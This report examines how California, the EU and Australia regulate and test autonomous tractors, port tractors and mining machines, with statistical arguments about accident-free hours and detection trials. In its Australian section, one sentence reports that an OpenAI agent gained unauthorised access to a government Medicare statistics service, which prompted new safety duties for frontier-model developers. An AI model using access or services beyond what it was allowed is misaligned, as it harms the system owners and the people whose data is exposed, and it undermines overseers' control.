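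Staged release uses the results from a few machines to decide whether to allow more machines or less supervision. Monarch planned a staged release, but its stages were very short. After 500 hours without an accident, the highest accident rate not ruled out is one in 167 hours, which would mean three accidents in the next 500 hours. The early stages therefore protect people only if the tractor is slow enough to do little harm or a supervisor can stop it.

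The number of machines can grow as the evidence does. A programme that started with 1,000 clean hours would take nearly 12 years to reach 3 million if its total doubled every year, or three and a half years if it grew tenfold every year. But a regulator has to decide beforehand what would justify each expansion. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, criticized the Monarch variance for lacking clear criteria for moving to large-scale use, and for covering only two sites for five years.

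Berg had argued for caution by quoting Vougioukas's view that automating farm equipment was not yet a solved problem. But in 2022 Vougioukas told the Board that California needed the tractors urgently, and that some kinds of accident would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in varied conditions. Both views are consistent with the statistics, because a short trial is unlikely to reveal rare accidents, even if the Board waits for it to finish.

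### Empty fields and four options

Cal/OSHA softened its position in August 2024, when its chief, Debra Lee, clarified in a memo to the Board that driverless tractors may operate where no workers are in the zone of danger. Cal/OSHA had designed the Monarch trial, which was then three years in, but Lee dismissed it as evidence on the question it was meant to answer because no workers had been in the fields when the tractors operated.

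In November 2024 the Board ordered staff to set up an advisory committee. The committee's goals included a plan for data collection, according to the invitation in the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The 26 members came from farming, manufacturing, labour, universities and state agencies, and met three times in 2025.

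The committee found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, because accident reporting systems do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. The absence of recorded injuries is therefore very weak evidence that the machines are safe. Driverless cars are easier to assess because their operators must report certain crashes to the federal regulator.

Staff then drew up four options:

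- allow only light, low-powered and slow machines in fields with people;
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following the stages that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses for driverless cars;
- require Cal/OSHA to approve any driverless machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
- make no new rule and rely on variances.

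A limit on weight and speed reduces the harm from a failure, so the regulator needs less proof that failures are rare. Lee had suggested limits of 500 pounds, 20 horsepower and 2 miles an hour. A machine at those limits carries about 90 joules of kinetic energy, while a 9,000-pound tractor and sprayer at 3.1 miles an hour carry about 3,900. A 500-pound machine could still injure someone it pinned against a post, but it is much less likely to kill. But few useful machines would qualify, as the Board's chair, Joseph Alioto, objected. Monarch's tractor, for example, had 40 horsepower, twice the suggested limit.

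An observer during testing would make the tests safer but would hide some failures. Approval before use could address this problem if Cal/OSHA asked for the right evidence, such as tests with dummies in dust and recordings of encounters with workers. If it asked only for accident-free hours, it would either approve machines on almost no evidence or wait for decades. The requirement to report near misses may be the most valuable part of the approval option, because it would produce the data the committee could not find.

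### Hazardous jobs and slow approvals

Farm groups argue that the rule puts workers at risk. In its petition, Monarch attributes about a third of farm deaths each year to tractor accidents, and a driver who is not on the tractor can't be crushed when it rolls over or breathe in the pesticide it sprays. Little calls driverless machines "the ultimate engineering control". A colleague at the Farm Bureau told the Board that under the status quo, workers are asked "to remain in hazardous tasks".

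This is a strong argument for mowing and spraying, where the driver is typically the only person present, as Kernazitskas observes. Since the 2024 memo, though, growers have been able to do such jobs without a driver on the tractor if the field is empty. The argument now matters most for work that needs people near the machine, where the driver's safety has to be weighed against the safety of everyone on foot. Little told Rice Farming that many types of farm work need people nearby.

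Manufacturers and growers also expect that approval would stall. Miiller predicted that hundreds of applications from dozens of companies would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, said that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would go out of business if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Monarch's experience supports these concerns, since agreeing on terms for three tractors took 19 months. An official from the state's pesticide regulator added that data might be obsolete by the time agencies had examined it. Approving a design with a defined set of tests would be quicker than negotiating each case, but California would first have to define the tests. The ISO 18497 standard, which the Farm Bureau and others want the state to rely on, leaves most of the tests to the manufacturer.

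Unions object mainly to the source of the evidence. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation said the only data showing that the machines were safe was "self-reported data from the industry". Rob Carrion, who represented an operating engineers' union on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which advocates for farmworkers, warned that dust, mud and branches could block or damage sensors. Berg was concerned that robots would set a pace of work that caused heat illness and strain injuries. A record of collisions would not include those injuries, no matter how many hours it covered.

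The safety researchers mostly favour a combination of measures. Shutske and others propose design standards, recorders for near misses, virtual boundaries, notices to workers, and a final performance review for models that will work near people. This combination is close to what the statistics support, because no single kind of evidence is likely to be enough and the machines that could hurt somebody would get the strictest review.

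### The rule after Monarch

The Board discussed the staff report on 20 November 2025. Manufacturers presented the result as a victory. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) reports that the Board declined to vote on a process that could have taken nearly a decade and asked the committee for a faster solution. According to Agri-Pulse, Alioto called the report purely informational and said no decision would come soon.

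One day earlier, Monarch had filed layoff notices for 97 workers, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Caterpillar acquired the company in April 2026, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Caterpillar Acquires Monarch Tractor* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Dallas Innovates' *Doubling Down on Autonomy, Caterpillar Acquires Self-Driving Electric Tractor Co. Monarch* reports that Monarch ceased operations the same month, after dealer lawsuits and financial trouble. The five-year variance expired on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. By then Monarch, which was supposed to complete the trial, no longer made tractors.

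Monarch's variance allowed supervised driverless tractors near workers, but the trial yielded little data because the workers weren't there. Miiller was therefore only partly right in telling The Mendocino Voice that the law made it impossible to collect the Californian workplace data the unions wanted, and that the collapse therefore changed nothing. Agtonomy, which makes driverless systems for tractors, applied for its own variance in January 2025. A new trial could be much more informative than Monarch's if Cal/OSHA required a minimum number of recorded encounters with people and had someone other than the maker check the recordings.

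The Board did not put driverless equipment on any agenda from January to August 2026, and the operator rule did not change. Meanwhile, at Bonterra's vineyards near Hopland, six robots of about 900 pounds each treat vines with ultraviolet light at night. The county's agricultural commissioner believes this counts as work in an empty field, though a person in the field controls the robots and Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that reading. The robots could log thousands of hours there without anyone learning whether they can detect a crew at work.

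The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026, more than eight years after the manufacturers' original petition. It describes this as the first meeting and gives the sections of the code to be revised as "TBD".

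## EU certification of machines that use AI for safety

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires some machines that rely on machine learning for safety to have a certificate before they are sold. The certificate must come from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Authorities can remove non-compliant machines from the market, and each country sets its own penalties, which may be criminal for serious infringements.

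### Who has to check a machine

Manufacturers put a CE mark on a machine to show that it meets EU safety requirements. Whether anyone else has to check it first depends on which of the regulation's lists the machine is on.

| Product | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Part A of the list, including some machine learning for safety | Always a notified body |
| Part B, including separately sold devices that detect people | The manufacturer alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, otherwise a notified body |
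| Everything else | The manufacturer alone |

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU has listed as a way to comply with its laws. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. One covers safety components sold separately, such as a camera unit that stops a vehicle when it detects people, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. A network that only counts apples has no safety function, so neither entry applies to it.

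For a machine with a built-in AI safety system, the strict procedure applies "in respect only of those systems". The manufacturer can still approve the brakes and tyres itself. A notified body could therefore certify a haul truck's detector without testing the truck on a wet ramp, although tyre grip was the deciding factor in the 2019 collision at Jimblebar.

### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

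Part A covers only systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", a phrase the regulation does not define. It could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, as the website Cristal Standards (2025) points out, or it could also include the far more common systems that learn during development and then stay fixed.

The wording favours the narrow reading. A fixed network responds to an image in the same way until its maker replaces it, so "self-evolving" is an odd description. Elsewhere, the regulation requires manufacturers to assess the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and to prevent dangerous changes during its "learning phase". The preamble refers to machines that can "learn to perform new actions".

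The purpose of the list favours the wide reading, which includes fixed networks in Part A. The reasons for putting a product in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and both apply to fixed networks. The Danish network that found barrels but missed people was fixed, since it had finished learning before its trial. An EU document on the reasons for replacing the old directive, available from the Austrian Parliament, lists a concern about whether manufacturers can fully assess machine-learning risks before sale. Leaving fixed networks out of Part A would exclude most of the systems behind that concern.

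Under the narrow reading, a fixed camera detector sold by itself would fall under Part B, and without a harmonised standard for it, the maker would need a notified body. Strangely, if the maker built the same detector into a driverless machine, neither part of the list would apply, and the maker could approve it without a notified body.

Paul Newman, chief executive of the British company Oxa, interprets the phrase broadly. He told Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, that machinery relying on machine learning for safety functions "can no longer be self-declared". Oxa already has a certificate, so it gains if its competitors need one too. Until the European Commission or a court settles the question, cautious manufacturers will probably go to a notified body, but others could freeze their networks before sale and declare their own machines compliant.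 The Commission can amend the list without a new law, so it could replace the phrase with a clearer one.

### What the notified body examines

Manufacturers can choose between three procedures. For machines built in series, the obvious choice is EU type-examination, in which a notified body examines a technical file and a specimen of the machine. The notified body can instead approve the manufacturer's whole quality system and audit it regularly, or examine a single machine, which suits one-off designs.

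The technical file contains the design, the risk assessment and the test results. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file also describes the system's capabilities and limitations, its data (including the training data), and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. The regulation doesn't list the training images themselves among the things to submit. National authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

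The notified body checks that the specimen matches the file and carries out tests. If the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, the body checks that it applied them correctly. If not, the body must judge whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the legal requirements. A certificate lasts up to five years.

Several of those requirements address failures that have occurred at mines. An autonomous machine must work in an enclosed zone with a protected boundary, or detect people, animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. It must brake safely on all ground and gradients its manufacturer allows for. Losing or regaining a network connection must not create a hazard, and the machine must not start unexpectedly. The Australian trucks that drove off near people when their connection returned would probably have failed that requirement.

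The regulation does not, however, set a maximum failure rate, a number of trials or a list of weather conditions. It also allows a design to fall short of a requirement that current technology cannot fully meet, provided it comes as close as possible. This leaves a lot to the notified body's judgement.

Tests on a specimen, like Monarch's accident-free hours, can't establish that failures are rare. Even 300 successful stops in front of a dummy would only rule out a miss rate above about 1 percent. The notified body has to rely on the manufacturer's records for evidence about rare failures, and its most useful contribution is checking how the manufacturer collected them. It could also bring test objects that are new to the network, but the regulation doesn't require this.

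### Software updates and renewals

A certificate covers the design that the notified body examined. The manufacturer must report any change that may affect compliance, and the notified body must approve it. A company that retrained its person detector would almost certainly need this approval. Caterpillar releases software about twice a year, so at that rate a machine could need ten approvals over a five-year certificate, though a release that did not change the safety functions might not need one.

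Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine already in use takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again. A change is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan or foresee it, it creates or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. If a mine fitted a driverless kit to an ordinary truck, the change would probably meet all three conditions.

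An update the manufacturer had planned would not count as substantial, but the original risk assessment should already have covered it. This is difficult for machine learning because makers often retrain a network in response to something they did not expect. For example, Deere could hardly have assessed its "floaters" class for birds in advance.

The conditions a machine works in can also change while its software stays the same. If neither the design nor the state of the art has changed when a certificate is due for renewal, the notified body renews it without new tests. This simplified procedure doesn't require the manufacturer to submit accident records or show that customers still use the machine in the conditions it was designed for. So a weeding robot could keep its certificate for ten years while farmers gradually moved it into taller crops.

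The law provides some protection between renewals. A manufacturer that learns its machine is dangerous must correct the fault and tell the authorities, who can also restrict a dangerous machine that meets every written requirement. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on their safety decisions. Manufacturers must keep these records for a year solely so that authorities can check compliance on request, and nobody has to search them for near misses.

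### Oxa's port tractor

The first public test of the new rules involved a terminal tractor, which tows trailers around ports and logistics yards. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reported on 9 December that the German testing group TÜV SÜD had certified a terminal tractor with Oxa's driving system as autonomous mobile machinery under the Machinery Regulation. Oxa can sell the tractor in the EU from 20 January 2027.

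The assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. According to Browning, TÜV SÜD says this is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. Newman calls it "a world-first for Physical AI", a term Oxa uses for machines that combine AI with robotics.

Other driverless terminal tractors had passed TÜV SÜD assessments under the old directive. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) describes one at a port near Tallinn, Estonia, and EVMagz reports a type-examination certificate for the company Embotech. "Certification" does not always mean the same thing in such announcements. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work for Fernride as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept, which "paves the way for further steps towards CE conformity".

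The old directive also let some manufacturers do without an outside assessor. Devir Saati reports that Charlatte Autonom issued its own declaration of conformity for a driverless tow tractor. Under the wide reading of the new regulation, a company can't do that if machine learning performs a safety function.

Oxa accepts legal responsibility as the manufacturer of the complete vehicle, not just its software. This is useful because failing to detect a person and sending a brake command too late can cause the same accident, and one company is now responsible for both. The certificate covers only one configuration. Oxa says its equipment can also be fitted to existing vehicles, but these may have weaker brakes or different camera views. The company plans to add more vehicle types during 2027.

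Neither Business Quarter nor Browning gives a detection rate, the number of trials or the weather during the tests. They describe the operating domain only as ports, distribution centres and industrial yards. A fuller description would state the lowest light, the thickest dust and the highest speed at which the tractor may work near people. The regulation requires the instructions for use to describe the areas where the machine may travel and work, so buyers should learn more than the public does.

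A notified body may release its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees. Oxa could therefore allow TÜV SÜD to publish the test conditions and results, perhaps leaving out trade secrets. Embotech has disclosed slightly more about a trial of its own system in the German port of Wilhelmshaven. Container News' *Embotech and EUROGATE complete pilot of autonomous terminal truck* reports that the system passed tests for 18 uses and worked in "all-weather conditions", but omits how often the truck met a person and how thick the fog was.

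### Heat, dust and glare in Dubai

The first certified tractors are going to Dubai, where Oxa's joint venture with the Dubai Future Foundation will use them in working ports. The venture's first site is Jebel Ali, according to *DP World to trial autonomous logistics at Dubai’s Jebel Ali Port* (Musa, 2026). The port's operator, DP World, runs more than 900 vehicles there.

Dubai is outside the EU, so the certificate has no legal force there. TÜV SÜD had to consider Gulf summer conditions only if Oxa included them in the tractor's intended use. Oxa may well have done so, since it was preparing to send tractors to Dubai, but the published accounts of the certificate do not mention heat, dust or glare. Jackson's *Oxa at the Port of Tyne* describes Oxa's demonstration of a converted terminal tractor at that port in north-east England, but a successful demonstration there is little evidence of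 how the tractor would perform at a desert port.

Heat mainly affects the hardware. A sensor or computer may shut down when it gets too hot, and engineers can find its limit in a heated chamber. Dust and glare are more likely to produce inputs unlike the network's training data, so the network could fail to detect a person even when every component is working within its temperature limits.

Oxa could answer most of these questions with trials at Jebel Ali. With a safety driver on board, it could drive a tractor running the certified software towards dummies in the afternoon heat, at sunset and in blowing dust, and publish how often the tractor stopped in time. If the detector did badly, Oxa would probably retrain it on images from Dubai. That might make the tractor safer, but the software would no longer be the version TÜV SÜD certified. Either way, operators remain responsible for assessing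 the risks at their own sites, according to Business Quarter.

### Farm and mining machines

The Machinery Regulation covers vehicles that do not need EU type approval, the separate system for road vehicles and farm tractors. It should therefore cover haul trucks too large for public roads, as well as driverless loaders and drill rigs. It excludes mine winding gear, which raises and lowers loads in a shaft. A company that builds machines for its own use has the same duties as one that sells them, so a mining company can't avoid the rules by assembling its own driverless trucks.

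Agricultural tractors are the main exception. The Machinery Regulation excludes tractors covered by EU Regulation 167/2013 and the systems designed for them, but it applies to machinery mounted on a tractor, such as a sprayer. If Deere sold its driverless 8R in Europe, the network that stops the tractor for people would not need a certificate under the Machinery Regulation.

A weeding robot or a self-propelled harvester is covered unless it legally counts as a tractor. Two driverless machines with the same cameras and network could therefore work in neighbouring orchard rows while only one needed assessment by a notified body, a difference that would make little sense to a picker standing between them.

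### The AI Act after the digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A machine with a learned anti-collision system could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap.

The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, notes that the proposal came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

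The new requirements could fill some of the gaps in certification. A memorandum from the Northern Ireland Assembly lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission has to carry over. They include rules on training data, human oversight and quality management, and Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Good monitoring might let a manufacturer discover, before anyone is hurt, that a robot has started failing to detect people in taller crops.

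These requirements will apply from 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation does. Until then, a machine must still meet all the regulation's existing safety requirements, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that it does. EUROGIP says the change is meant to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but cautions that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

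The new rules will cover only machinery that counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and one condition for that is that the product needs a third-party assessment. If the narrow reading of "self-evolving behaviour" prevailed, a machine with a fixed network might therefore need neither a notified body in 2027 nor the additional monitoring in 2028.

### Cost, assessors and missing standards

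Small companies will find certification hardest to afford. In the regulation's preamble, the EU estimates that 98 percent of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, and it tells notified bodies to consider their needs when setting fees. If certification cost €300,000 (an invented figure), it would add €300 to the price of each machine for a company that sells 1,000, but €15,000 for one that sells 20. Oxa raised $103 million in 2026, so its success is weak evidence that a small maker of orchard robots could afford the same process.

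Manufacturers can recover some of the cost because one certificate covers every machine of the same design throughout the EU, whereas California's variance covered only three specific tractors. Newman describes the result as "a certified vehicle ready for commercial deployment". Business Quarter notes that certification also gives insurers and prospective operators some independent evidence. Michael Hurwitz of PA Consulting told Browning that the way engineers and assessors had worked together "could be a beacon for others to follow".

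A shortage of assessors could delay sales, though there is little evidence yet of how serious it will be. TÜV SÜD assessed the Oxa, Fernride and Embotech systems, which suggests experience with driverless yard vehicles is concentrated in one organisation. But EU states have been able to authorise notified bodies under the new regulation since January 2024, and TÜV NORD, another German testing company, also advertises assessments under it. If demand rises quickly in 2027, both new machines and updates may have to wait. A manufacturer that had found a dangerous fault in its detector could then have a corrected version ready but still be waiting for its approval.

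The manufacturer also chooses and pays the notified body, which gives that body some reason to be lenient. To limit this, the regulation bars a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same type-examination, and requires a notified body that refuses a certificate to tell the others.

The lack of technical standards is a more serious problem. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards for AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology. FERNRIDE (2024) reported that its evaluation by TÜV SÜD involved interpreting existing standards for a new kind of vehicle.

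TÜV NORD's list of machinery standards includes ISO 13849 and ISO 25119, which cover the safety-related parts of control systems. These standards help engineers make sure that a stop command reaches the brakes, but they are much less useful for judging whether a network will recognise a crouching person in dust and send that command.

The regulation also gives the lack of standards as one reason for requiring an outside assessor, since a manufacturer that invents its own tests should not be the only one to judge them. A good assessor can ask for harder tests than the manufacturer would have chosen. But two notified bodies may test the same detector very differently until the standards organisations agree on test objects, weather conditions and pass marks, or the Commission sets them. The regulation allows the Commission to do so if the standards organisations fail to deliver. Because notified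 bodies' reports are confidential, a port or farm choosing between two certified machines may be unable to tell which passed the harder tests.

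## Australia's choice of voluntary AI guidance

Australia has no counterpart to the EU's certificate for machines that rely on machine learning for safety. The federal government proposed compulsory testing for high-risk AI in September 2024, but in December 2025 it chose to rely on voluntary guidance and existing law. For farm and mining machines, the existing law matters more than the guidance, because general safety duties already require manufacturers to test, although they do not specify the tests.

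### The guardrails proposed in 2024

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) proposed ten "guardrails", or duties, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Earlier that year, the government had reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm.

Guardrail 4 would have required an organisation to test its model against objective and measurable criteria "before placing a high-risk AI system on the market", and then to monitor it in use. Two other guardrails would have helped outsiders check the results, one by requiring organisations to keep records and the other by requiring a conformity assessment, which certifies that a system complies.

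A driverless tractor would very probably have counted as high-risk, because the criteria included risks to a person's physical safety. But guardrail 4 does not mention weather, dust or ground conditions. Its example is a facial recognition system, which the developer would have to test for accuracy across different social groups. The tests would depend on the system's intended use and risks, so a regulator could have asked a tractor manufacturer for trials in dust, but a manufacturer that had tested only in clear air might still have claimed to comply.

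The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law and adapt existing laws to it, or pass a single AI Act. Amending existing laws could have left machinery with work safety inspectors, who know about brakes and guards but perhaps less about neural networks. A new AI regulator might have understood neural networks but lacked the inspectors' knowledge of machinery.

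At the same time, the government published a voluntary version for organisations to use while it considered the proposal. The department's *The 10 guardrails* tells them to "thoroughly test AI systems and AI models before deployment". The department's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) explains that the first nine voluntary guardrails closely matched the proposed compulsory ones. The tenth replaced certification through conformity assessment with a recommendation to consult the people affected.

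Some in the industry wanted binding rules. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024) urged the government to aim to have the guardrails in place before the next election.

### Guidance in place of guardrails

In October 2025, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices. Under the guidance, organisations should set criteria and test methods that "reflect the intended use, context and potential risks", test before deployment and document the results. A named person should then authorise deployment based on those results. If the supplier did the testing, the buyer should ask for the methods and results and compare them with its own criteria. Higher-risk uses also need an independent review of the testing, though the reviewer may work for the same organisation.

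This is good advice for a mine or a farm, and a careful reader would take "context" to include a wet ramp or a dusty field, but the testing practices mention neither. The guidance's only example of a machine is an autonomous forklift moving pallets in a warehouse, where rain and mud are unlikely to be a problem. The forklift appears in a list of features that may increase risk, with no suggestion of how to test it.

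The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025. Under its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, established laws are the foundation for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator is responsible for its own sector. The chapter contains no instruction for companies to test before deployment. It lists reviews of the law on healthcare, medical software, copyright, privacy and consumer protection, but not machinery. The law firm MinterEllison concluded in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that Australia would have no standalone AI Act and would not make the proposed guardrails compulsory. Johnson (2025) wrote in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that the government had given business what it wanted.

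### New duties for frontier developers

The government partly changed course on 10 November 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). He was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service for Medicare statistics (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). Developers would have to assess risks, report incidents and have third parties evaluate their models.

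EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that these duties would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, and that the government has set no date for introducing the legislation. The network in Deere's 2022 tractor had 10 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a frontier model has, so the duties would almost certainly not apply to a tractor manufacturer. The government now accepts the case for outside evaluation of frontier models, but it has not revived its 2024 proposal for other high-risk AI.

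Australia's AI Safety Institute also concentrates on frontier models. The National AI Plan created it with a budget of about $30 million, according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. It was still recruiting staff in March 2026, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) noted in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point*. A later ministerial statement, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, reports that the institute had begun testing frontier systems, finished a project on the risks of several AI agents working together, and set up research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency.

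The institute's *About us* page describes international tests of how AI works in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or commit fraud, but it does not mention machinery. However, the institute's goals include testing new AI "applications" and supporting regulators, so a state safety inspector could reasonably ask it to help judge a tractor's person detector. That might be its most useful contribution to machine safety, since few inspectors are likely to have tested a neural network.

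The ministers' statement also makes AI safety at work one of five priorities for a forum on AI and employment, but proposes no tests for machines.

### Safety duties that already apply

Most Australian states base their work safety laws on the national model Work Health and Safety Act. It requires businesses that design, manufacture, import or supply machinery for workplaces to make sure, so far as is "reasonably practicable", that the machinery is safe. Designers and manufacturers must carry out or arrange whatever testing this requires. Importers and suppliers must do the same or make sure somebody else has done it. All of them must pass on adequate information about the test results and the conditions for safe use. A business that uses the machine must protect its workers and anyone else its work puts at risk.

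The law therefore already requires testing before sale, but the extent depends on the words "reasonably practicable". As Grain Producers Australia summarises the test, a business has to weigh:

- how likely the harm is and how serious it would be;
- what people know about the risk and the ways of reducing it;
- whether suitable precautions are available;
- after all that, whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

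A driverless sprayer that fails to detect somebody could kill them. A day of driving it at a dummy in dust would be a small burden by comparison, so a manufacturer would have trouble defending a decision to skip it. A court would be unlikely to demand the 300,000 staged encounters that the earlier calculation for California required. The manufacturer has to decide how much testing between these two extremes is enough, and may learn whether a court agrees only after an accident.

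Voluntary guidance can influence that decision by adding to what people know about the risk. Now that the National AI Centre has advised buyers to ask for test results, a large mining company could hardly claim that it did not know to ask. The centre lists work safety law, negligence and product liability among the laws that may apply when an AI system causes harm, and it gives a defect in a system's testing as one possible basis for product liability.

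Inspectors can enforce safety duties before anyone is hurt, as Western Australia's regulator did with its improvement notice after the Jimblebar collision. But they first have to find the problem, and a tractor manufacturer does not have to send its test results to a regulator before selling the machine. An inspector may therefore not hear about a weak detector until it has failed to detect someone.

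### Testing an autonomous sprayer

Suppose a grain grower buys a driverless sprayer with a boom 36 metres wide that travels at 20 kilometres an hour. On wet ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it needs a little over 7 metres to react and stop, by the same calculation as for the mower earlier. But the boom reaches 18 metres to each side. If the cameras are in the middle of the machine, level with the boom, they have to detect a person in the path of its tip from

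√(18² + 7²) ≈ 19 metres

The first version of Deere's camera system detected obstacles up to 16 metres away, which would not be far enough for this sprayer, but the second version's range of 24 metres would be. A manufacturer that moved a proven detector from a tractor with a narrow plough to a sprayer would therefore have to test it again, even if the software had not changed.

The table shows how the work might be divided under the general duties. Neither the model Act nor the industry code for farm machinery lists tests in this detail.

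| Who | What to test or check |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Detection of standing, crouching and partly hidden people across the full width of the boom, in dust and low sun; stopping on wet soil with a full tank; restarting after a lost signal |
| Importer and dealer | Whether the manufacturer did those tests on the model sold in Australia; whether the machine suits this farm |
| Grower | Stop controls, field boundaries and radio coverage on the farm; several approaches to a dummy; the same checks after a repair or update |

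The grower has to rely on the manufacturer for evidence about rare failures, because the manufacturer can combine test results from many machines. In an afternoon, a grower might drive the sprayer at a dummy 20 times. If it stopped every time, that would rule out only a miss rate above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Such a trial could still reveal a camera that had come loose in transport or a boom that blocked part of the view.

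By law, the grower should receive adequate information about those results, but "adequate" could mean a sentence in the manual or a table of detection rates. Following the National AI Centre's advice, the grower could ask how many approaches were tested, how many the machine missed and how thick the dust was. One customer has little power to insist on an answer, though a large farming company or an association of growers might have more.

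The rules on pesticides are much stricter. Spraying must comply with the pesticide's registered label or permit, which may forbid spraying in certain winds. According to Grain Producers Australia, the person who starts the sprayer is legally responsible for how it applies the pesticide. The grower may therefore have a precise legal wind limit to prevent pesticide drift, but no such limit for the dust that could stop the machine from detecting a worker.

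### The code for farm machinery

Growers have guidance written for these machines in a code that Grain Producers Australia published in 2021 with the Tractor and Machinery Association and the Society of Precision Agriculture Australia. Deere, AGCO, CNH, Kubota and Nufarm Croplands also contributed. The code covers only work in the field. On public roads, an operator should keep the machine in full view and under manual control.

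Some of its advice would address failures described earlier. It recommends that a driverless operation be at least as safe as an ordinary one, even if the machine loses its communications. It also advises growers to test emergency stops regularly, test the machine again after a repair or upgrade, and report equipment incidents to the dealer, who passes the report on to the manufacturer. These reports could alert the manufacturer to missed detections.

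The farm code drew on Western Australia's mining code. Like that code, it bases commissioning tests on the manufacturer's procedures, sets no pass marks, and suggests stopping work in "adverse weather" without defining the term. It lists sliding and skidding as risks but does not recommend a test on wet ground.

Parts of the farm code fit mines better than farms. Its list of hazards includes a failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into a real one, the mapping error behind the 2014 collision at the Jimblebar mine. It also says that farm businesses "must" prepare a project management plan and that submitting it is a legislative requirement. Mining law in Western Australia does require such a plan, but the farm code does not name a farming law that does, or a recipient for the plan. Since the code reserves "must" for legal duties, a grower could easily mistake this recommendation for a legal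 duty.

Under the model Act, a code has special status as evidence in court only if a minister has approved it. In August 2021, Grain Producers Australia began talks with Western Australia to seek formal endorsement of the code, according to Grain Central's *Code of Practice drives the future of autonomous farm machinery* (2021). GroundCover's *Autonomous agriculture just a step away* later reported that the code was with the state government for endorsement before a national launch. If a code is not approved, a prosecutor could still try to use it to show what the industry knew about a hazard, but would probably have to do more to persuade the court that it is relevant.

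Rohan Rainbow, who led the work on the code, called it "a surrogate for regulation that is industry developed" in Harper Adams University's *Code of Practice for autonomous crop equipment planned*. It can substitute for regulation only if growers know about it and follow it. Grain Central's *TMA, GPA, SPAA renew partnership around autonomous code* (2024) reports that the three organisations behind the code agreed in June 2024 to work together for another three years, partly to raise awareness of it. They might also update the code's list of standards, which still has the edition of ISO 18497 that ISO replaced in July 2024.

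### How many organisations follow voluntary practices

The best available figures on compliance with voluntary AI practices come from the Responsible AI Index, a survey of Australian organisations published in August 2025. According to the National AI Centre, 78 percent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29 percent had put the relevant practices in place. The survey placed 12 percent of organisations in its leading category, up 4 percent from 2024. Confidence had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees.

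The centre does not give the sample size for these figures, so the improvement is hard to judge. If "4 percent" means a rise from 8 to 12 percent of organisations, chance could just about explain the change with 400 organisations in each year's survey, but would be an unlikely explanation with 1,000.

The gap between 78 and 29 percent is too large to be due to chance in a survey of any reasonable size. It suggests many organisations approve of responsible practices without adopting them. However, the survey covered AI use in general, so the gap may be smaller among companies whose machines can kill people. The survey also came out two months before the October 2025 guidance, which was meant to be easier to follow than the 2024 standard.

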